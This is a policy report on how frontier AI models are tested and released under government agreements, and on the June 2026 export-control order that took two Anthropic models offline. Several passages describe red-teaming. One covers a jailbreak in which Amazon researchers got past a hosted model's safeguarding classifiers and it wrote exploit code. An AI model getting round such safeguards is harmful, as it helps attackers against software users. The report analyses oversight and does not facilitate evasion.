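# Government Agreements on Releasing Frontier AI Models, and Whether a Release Can Be Revoked When an Agreement Ends

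## Who decides when an AI model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing ones. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead in building them. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are developing their own, as are Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. Since 2023, developers have made agreements with governments on who tests a new frontier model, who may use it first and when the public gets it. Most of the agreements are voluntary, and any of them can end. Whether a model then has to come off the market depends largely on who had the power to release it.

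### From training to public access

A developer trains a model by feeding enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so developers who don't publish the weights guard them closely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes (closed computing environments) without live internet access, because it can't yet rely on the model to act as intended.

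Internal testing is meant to establish what the model can do and how much harm it could help someone cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's procedure for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. It has three tiers for cyberattacks, and one way for a model to reach the top tier is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Staff treat the results of any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later get more out of it than the testers did. If the risk that remains after safeguards is higher than OpenAI accepts, the company holds the model back until it has added more safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company records its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions that might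 invalidate it. OpenAI's own employees may use the model for practical work before outsiders can.

Outside testers come next. In the United States, the main public one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST describes developers' work with the center as voluntary. The government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, when the president ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains the change.

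By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure the model's underlying ability. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organizations join its own staff in attacking the model's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

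A small office, CAISI, does the American share of this work. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Outsiders therefore have little way of knowing what CAISI found in a given model, or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

Some models next go through a limited release, in which the developer gives only chosen customers access. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The policy researcher Dean Ball and the law scholar Kevin Frazier report in *Kicking the Tires* (2026) that the UK institute found Mythos could complete, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. Anthropic gave the model to selected private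 organizations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government, so that they could take precautions before such tools spread.

A limited release can also lengthen the public's wait for a model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it, meaning organizations chosen to use it before the public. Public release typically comes after the partners get access, so the total delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

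The public gets access last, and may get a different product from the one the partners had. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. CAISI's agreements also provide for assessment after release, and Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to look for people getting around the safeguards.

### Hosted models and published weights

Most of the models in these agreements are hosted, meaning they run on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers. A user sends a request, and the servers send back a reply. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* stresses that the user never sees the weights, architecture or source code. To end access, the developer only has to make its servers stop answering. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, the company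 pulled both models for everyone within hours, according to law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

A developer cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Anyone can download the file, copy it and run it on their own machines, and a skilled user can train the safeguards away. The developer can delete the file from its own site, but not the copies others have made. A government could still forbid people to use or host the model, but it would have to enforce the ban against each holder, many of them abroad. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI has since assessed it, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records. Whatever the assessment found, copies already downloaded could not be recalled.

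Recall works imperfectly even for a hosted model. People keep the answers they have already received. A rival can also train its own model on a hosted model's answers to huge numbers of questions, a technique called distillation, and Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories do this to its models. Recall can also cut off more people than intended. The June order concerned foreigners, but Americans lost the models too because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Still, revoking a release is practical mainly for hosted models, because they have an operator who can obey an order.

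### The company's decision and the government's part in it

In the United States, software companies decide for themselves when a product is ready to release, while drug makers and aircraft manufacturers need a regulator's approval before selling theirs. Frontier AI models fall under the same default as other software. California's frontier AI law requires OpenAI to document how it assesses catastrophic risk, but under OpenAI's own framework, the company decides whether a risk is acceptable.

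Ball and Frazier looked in May 2026 for a federal statute that would let the president require developers to submit models for review before release, and found no good candidate. The most plausible was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry to meet national defense needs, but they thought compelled disclosure of a model didn't fit neatly into any of its powers. Executive Order 14409, issued a month later and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing one. Binding rules would have to come from Congress, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The weakness of a voluntary system is that a major developer can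 decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

However, the clause establishes only that one section of the order does not create a licensing power. Elsewhere, the order preserves any authority agencies already had under other laws, and Commerce relied on authority of that kind when it acted against Anthropic ten days later.

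In practice the government takes part in release decisions to four degrees:

- The company tells the government what is coming. OpenAI previewed its plans for GPT-5.6, and the model's capabilities, to officials before the June 2026 launch.
- The government tests the model. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate their models before the public can use them.
- The government asks for a delay or a limit. At officials' request OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners first.
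- The government requires a license. The June 12 letter obliged Anthropic to obtain one before any export of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

The last of these involves a second Commerce Department body, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is a licensing and enforcement agency that administers the Export Administration Regulations, according to the Commerce Department's *Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. It can immediately impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it a private notice, which lawyers call an is-informed letter.

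A company may ignore a government request without breaking the law, but it may not export without a required license. The Center for American Progress argues that this legal difference no longer matters. It takes Commerce's export order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer, which leaves the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. The timing fits that reading, since OpenAI accepted a limit on GPT-5.6 two weeks after that order. OpenAI wrote only that it was acting at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. His comments are good evidence that OpenAI was reluctant, but weaker evidence that it was afraid. Companies also had other reasons to go along. Before these events, Ball and Frazier had argued that developers should accept voluntary testing, partly to avoid mandatory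 review.

### What revoking a release could mean

"Revoking" a release could mean any of three government acts, which require different legal powers.

US agencies have no general power to order software, including AI models, off the market. Releasing a model is the company's business decision, so there is no official act to annul. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills proposed in Congress by early December 2026 that would let a regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt such models, but none of the three is law.

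A government can also leave the company's release decision in place and impose a new legal requirement that makes continued access unlawful. In June, Commerce told Anthropic that serving Fable 5 to foreign persons now required a license, which Anthropic did not have, but it did not declare the launch invalid. Anthropic's statement described the result as "recalling" a commercial model, and for customers the effect was the same as a recall. The legal difference matters because a new requirement is valid only if a statute authorizes it. If export law doesn't cover answering a foreign person's question over the internet, the requirement fails, however dangerous the model may be.

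The government can also withdraw a permission that it granted. Drug and aircraft regulators can do this because they approved the product in the first place. American frontier models normally have no such approval to withdraw. The closest equivalent is a letter of June 26, 2026, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of named organizations, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter lifted a requirement that his own department had imposed two weeks earlier, although it reads like a permission and the listed organizations probably took it as one. Revoking the letter would reimpose the requirement, and the department would again need a law that supports it. The MONITOR Act, another of the pending bills, would create a true permission by requiring approval before a developer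 could release an advanced model.

What triggers a revocation is a separate question from its legal form. One possible trigger is a breach, a failure to keep a promise. A breach is easy to prove when the promise is exact, such as a promise to deliver a model to testers 30 days before launch. Many promises in this field are vaguer. Lutnick's June 26 letter states that Anthropic "has committed to work with the U.S. government" on protocols, standards and releases, and Axios notes that the letter does not elaborate. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken such a commitment unless it refused to talk at all.

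An agreement lapses when it expires or one side withdraws, without either side being at fault. Governments withdraw as well as companies. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require testing of AI models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no model went offline as a result. CAISI has also renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to fit the current administration's directives. NIST describes a testing agreement as giving evaluators access to a model, and nothing in that description requires the agreement to stay in force for the model to remain on the market.

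The last possibility is that everyone has kept the agreement and it is still in force, but the facts that justified the release have changed. A typical case is the discovery of a new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that someone would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. By the company's account, the government issued the June order because it believed it had learned of a jailbreak, which Anthropic considered narrow and minor. Rozenshtein reports a harsher account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and the company refused. Even by that account, new information prompted the order. Refusing the request would be a breach only if Anthropic had promised to grant it, and Sacks mentions no such promise in the account Rozenshtein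 gives.

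## 2023 to May 2026: promises to governments without penalties

Between July 2023 and May 2026, the leading AI developers made several rounds of promises to the US, British and South Korean governments about what they would do before releasing a model. The early rounds were general pledges to test models and manage their risks. In later rounds, companies agreed to hand unreleased models to government evaluators. The companies kept the final decision on release throughout. The published texts and official announcements give governments no right to delay a model and set no penalty for breaking a promise.

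| Agreement | Companies | Duty before release | When government testers get the model | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Have staff and outside experts attack the model to find flaws | No set time | When regulations on the same issues take effect |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first | Hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's own thresholds | No set time | None |
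| US AI Safety Institute memoranda, August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Give access to major new models | Before and after release | None announced |
| UK memorandum, December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Give "priority technical access" to frontier models | No set time | 36 months after signing |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI (OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs) | Allow government evaluation | Before and after release | None announced |

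### The White House and Seoul commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises, to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Of the eight commitments, the one most relevant to releasing models concerns red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. The companies promised to do this themselves and to bring in independent experts for every major public release within the commitments' scope. The tests would cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, bias, and a model's capacity to control physical systems or copy itself.

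The companies promised to test their models, but not that the models would achieve any particular result. A company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, fault all eight commitments for not defining satisfactory conduct. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind the leader could release its best model without being required to test it. The September version closed this gap for later signatories by comparing a new model with the same company's previous best.

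Some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable, the Associated Press reported in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023). The companies intended to honor the commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. The text does not specify a country or level of government, so it is unclear whether a state law such as California's would count. President Trump's repeal of the Biden executive order in January 2025 did not undo the commitments, which the companies had made separately.

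At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further promises to the British and South Korean governments. The signatories included the main American developers, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. They said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France, and define thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

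The Seoul pledge is the only one in the table that could oblige a company to hold a model back. However, each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and decides for itself whether a model exceeds them. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons. A company whose model slightly exceeds a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, publish its reasons and release the model.

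The Seoul text is harder to interpret for models already on the market. No clause expressly requires a company to withdraw one, but the companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, and to "further develop and deploy" it only while they judged its remaining risks to be below the thresholds. Read strictly, this could mean that a developer must switch off a hosted model once new evidence puts its risks above a threshold, though a developer could reasonably argue that the promise covers only new releases.

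### Early access for government testers

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The memoranda created a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

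The announcement does not say how many days before launch a company is to deliver a major model, or define "major." On those terms alone, a company could deliver a model the night before launch and still comply. The memoranda may contain a stricter timetable, but they do not appear to be public, so outsiders could not tell if a company missed it.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements with CAISI in May 2026. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST describes the product improvements that may follow as voluntary, so a company can reject CAISI's advice without breaking its agreement. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the company's side of the deal mainly as joint research on test methods, data sets and ways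 of probing for unexpected behavior, and gives no date by which Microsoft will hand over a model.

Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that with these three companies, every major American frontier developer had agreed to testing before release. Its count covers five companies and leaves out Meta.

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on agreements for its access. The most specific published one is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025). Under it, the company gives the institute priority access to its frontier models and exchanges technical information with it for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. OpenAI promised less in the government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), in which the two sides agree that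 their work "may include" a new program for sharing technical information and joint research on safeguards. Neither document requires the company to wait for the institute's results before launching a model.

### What it takes to leave

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do, usually without creating duties that a court would enforce. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the American memoranda as not legally binding, and the two British ones expressly state the same about themselves. A company can leave such an arrangement by no longer sending its models, and a government can leave by no longer testing them. Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain has an expiry date but no procedure for early exit, and it has little need for one because neither side is legally bound.

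CAISI also uses a more formal contract called a CRADA, a research and development agreement in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner divide the work and settle rights to the results. NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* that CAISI had signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for secure computing.

The form of the May 2026 agreements is only partly known. A spokesperson said that the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST calls the other three simply "agreements". If they are CRADAs, the companies may have to give notice before leaving or meet other duties that a memorandum would not impose. Even then, a company that walked out would be breaking a research contract rather than selling a product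 illegally.

An administration that lost interest could also let the testing lapse. Tom's Hardware notes that CAISI had no permanent legal standing in May 2026 because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have provided it.

A company that leaves might still face other consequences, because the government is also its customer and regulator. Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 shows that an agreement with one agency does little to protect a company from another. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its model's restrictions on autonomous weapons. By early May, with two lawsuits unresolved, Anthropic had renegotiated its testing deal with CAISI. The Pentagon dispute was not about model testing, but any developer thinking of withdrawing from CAISI would have noticed it.

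### How well companies kept their promises

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given British officials access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry whether voluntary promises were enough given these problems, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the new agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". Anthropic did give the British institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launching it in June 2024, and the institute completed its tests, according to MeriTalk.

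The most systematic evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and searched for the companies' own disclosures that they had met each one. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest with their co-authors. The evidence runs to the end of 2024.

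The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple, which had signed only that July, got 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the first group's usual practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, some of the high scores reflect what companies would have done anyway.

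The results were weaker on the commitments that matter most for release. Companies averaged 35% on red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their tests covered every risk the commitment lists. They were also the only two documented as sharing non-public information with the government, through their 2024 memoranda with the US institute. All 16 companies had published their models' capabilities, but only five had published safety evaluations.

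Companies scored worst on protecting unreleased model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary but 23% in their results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which gets zero in the text but full marks in the detailed scores. Changing one of the 16 companies from 0% to 100% raises the average by about six percentage points. On either figure, most companies had published nothing that met the test.

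These scores measure disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have had good security without publishing details that could help thieves. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. Scores can also be too high. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models passed automatically. So the study is better evidence that the public could not check the promises than that companies broke them.

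Meta disagreed with Wang and colleagues about what the commitment on information sharing meant. The company claimed to have met it by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers credited the material as public reporting but not as information sharing, which they took to mean telling governments or other companies something the public didn't already know. Companies had committed to "work toward information sharing", which fits either reading. No agreed body could rule on the meaning, so a company could declare itself compliant and nobody could authoritatively contradict it.

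According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described specific security improvements they made after CAISI and the British institute tested their systems. These are the companies' own accounts of problems they chose to disclose, but they show that evaluators could get flaws fixed without having the power to block a product.

### Whether voluntary testing is enough

On the day CAISI announced its 2026 agreements, Ball and Frazier proposed that developers send it any model with materially new capabilities for testing two or three weeks before general release. If the tests indicated a threat to critical infrastructure or other important systems, CAISI would alert the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend government and private networks. If CISA's director then decided that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the director could draw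 on an existing federal fund to help states, towns and private organizations find weaknesses and protect their networks.

The proposal uses the waiting period to prepare possible victims. It includes no power to extend the wait, so a developer could launch on schedule regardless of what CAISI found. Ball and Frazier think companies would take part because skipping the tests would expose them to blame. They imagine a developer releasing a model with strong hacking abilities days before the November elections. Losing candidates might claim that someone had used it to tamper with the vote, and the developer would struggle to answer them if no government body had examined the model first. They add that CISA would have to carefully guard what it learned about a model, or companies would conclude that cooperating led to leaks.

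Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, supports the plan out of distrust of mandatory government approval. If a company needs approval before it can earn anything from a model, officials can demand concessions in return. They might first ask for safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel points to China, where a duty to register algorithms and AI services gradually became a licensing system as regulators withheld approval on ideological grounds. American courts and free-speech law would make a similar shift harder, but Loesel's point about bargaining power doesn't depend on the comparison with China.

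Developers that take part in voluntary testing launch later than rivals that do not, as Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). They were discussing a draft presidential order with a window of up to 90 days, much longer than the one Ball and Frazier had suggested. They also doubted whether CAISI had enough staff to handle the queue, since developers had recently released six models within three months. They still thought voluntary testing was worth these drawbacks.

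A more basic objection is that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer who does not want to be bound. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) raises this objection to the order that Trump eventually signed in June, but the objection applies equally to the earlier agreements. The article gives three cases: a reckless developer, one that a foreign adversary controls, and one that cooperates today but later changes its mind. It argues that mandatory review would be workable at least for cyber capabilities, because testers can establish fairly objectively whether a model can exploit a given flaw.

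Ball and Frazier asked what the executive branch could do with its existing powers, and their answer can be right even if Congress ought to make review compulsory. But they rely on fear of public blame, which works best on large companies with reputations to protect, and most of those had already signed up. That fear does little to restrain a reckless newcomer or a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights, though an American licensing law would also struggle to reach the foreign laboratory.

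Legislation would make the clearest difference for an American developer that decides to leave its agreement with CAISI. In May 2026, such a developer might have faced a consumer-protection case if it had misled customers about its testing. But if it had openly told CAISI that it was leaving, it could have released its next model the following day. Ball and Frazier had found no federal law that would clearly have stopped it.

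## June 2026: a voluntary review order, then two models withdrawn

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which kept testing before release voluntary. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. Both actions grew out of official alarm about what an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do to other people's software.

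### Mythos Preview and the postponed order

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One test used flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had discovered. Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to work overnight on a way to run code on someone else's machine, and they had a finished attack by morning.

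Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so officials had reason to expect the same of other companies' next models. In the UK AI Security Institute's April tests, however, Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

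More than 99% of the flaws that Anthropic had found were still unpatched when it announced the model. It therefore gave access only to members of a program called Project Glasswing, who would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the program began with 12 partners and soon added about 40 more American software companies, in consultation with US security agencies.

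Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the government's response, largely because of the danger to banks. He and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them, according to *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026). In mid-April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both sides tried to keep the company's dispute with the Pentagon out of the conversation, according to *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (Axios, 2026).

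The White House then drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily show new models to the government. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traces the draft to concern about systems like Mythos. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called the president to object that voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

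Trump signed an order on June 2, without a ceremony. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the May draft in full. The only important difference in the section on frontier models is that the draft let the government have a model for up to 90 days before other organizations got it, and the signed order cut this to 30. The draft already contained the clause disclaiming any licensing power, which directly answered Sacks's objection.

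### What the order asks of developers

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns defending computer systems. For example, it gave Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Section 3 covers the release of frontier models. It gave Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to develop a test of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for sharing models.

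Under section 3(a), a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a threshold on a classified benchmark. The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Because the benchmark is secret, developers can't work out for themselves whether their models qualify, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The designation depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

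Under the order, an intelligence agency decides which models matter, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role. Developers had built their testing relationships with CAISI over nearly two years.

Under Section 3(b), the voluntary framework should let a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access before the trusted partners get theirs, with protections for the developer's trade secrets. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses first.

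The text published in the Federal Register does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. Section 3 gives officials no power to extend the 30 days or veto a partner, and it does not cover models that are already public.

Joint selection still gives officials some influence, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the government can favor some companies over others. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that the NSA director's wide discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. But he also called the order a step in the right direction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it.

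### How a license requirement could follow a promise of no licensing

The licensing disclaimer in Section 3(c) covers only what is "in this section" of the order. Section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws.

An agency can't use the order's voluntary framework as its legal basis for requiring a license, but it can still use any licensing power that Congress has granted elsewhere. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), for example, lets the Commerce Department require licenses for certain exports. The president could have told Commerce not to use export controls on frontier models, but he did not, so the department had the same powers after the order as before it. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted on June 12, he relied on ECRA and the export regulations, not on the order. Lawyers dispute whether those rules cover a hosted model, and the order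 doesn't settle that question.

Section 5(a) used language found in most executive orders, but the administration's public descriptions of the order went further than its text. The summary in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) omits the words "in this section", so the disclaimer seems to cover the whole order. The White House also posted on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", saying that such government overreach would chill free speech and innovation. A developer that relied on these statements could reasonably have been surprised by what happened ten days later.

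It would have had no case in court on that basis, though, because under section 5(c) the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer challenging a license requirement would have to argue that the export laws didn't support it.

### From launch to shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was an upgrade to April's Mythos Preview and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. In its launch post, Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model.

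Fable 5 was meant for general use. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would get help only with those requests and not with dangerous ones.

A source close to Anthropic says in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told officials about the launch several times and they had not objected. A person close to the company told the Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment. Both claims come from Anthropic's side. Even if officials did approve the launch, no law required that approval, and their informal consent did not stop another part of the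 government from acting three days later.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 that week. They found a way to prompt it that got past some of its safeguards, and it identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him.

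Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, give a slightly different origin. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. If so, the government did not act on Jassy's word alone, although nobody has published what the other companies told it.

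On Friday morning, Bessent, Wiles, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others met to decide what to do. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had presented Amazon's findings to the NSA and believed it had "proof".

Accounts of the next few hours conflict. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they couldn't reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for him around noon and reached him by phone within an hour and 15 minutes. Amodei then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Lutnick.

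An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. The government had not yet issued a legal order, and the models stayed up. The order came more than four hours after the call and took effect immediately.

Anthropic received Lutnick's letter at 5:21 p.m. Until further notice, the company would need an individual license to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. The letter also applied to deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Export rules treat these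 as exports to that person's country. Anthropic would therefore need a license to release either model to a French engineer on a work visa at its San Francisco office, as it would for a customer in Paris.

Lutnick warned of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. He cited an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not mention cybersecurity or Amazon's findings, as Gizmodo points out in *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. He explained how to apply for a license, but the published accounts mention no repair or test that would get the license requirement lifted. Anthropic had to infer from the day's phone calls what the government wanted it to fix.

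As written, the letter left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, and serving even one foreign user without a license could expose it to prosecution. Users had lost access to both models by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government aimed from the start to shut the models down for everyone, and that officials used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply in no other way. The 1 p.m. demand supports the first claim, since officials were then asking Anthropic to remove the models altogether. There is less evidence of what officials knew about Anthropic's ability to sort its users, although the company had an obvious chance to raise this when it made its spoken objections that afternoon.

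The order also cut off America's allies. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption, but Trump refused. The British government's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

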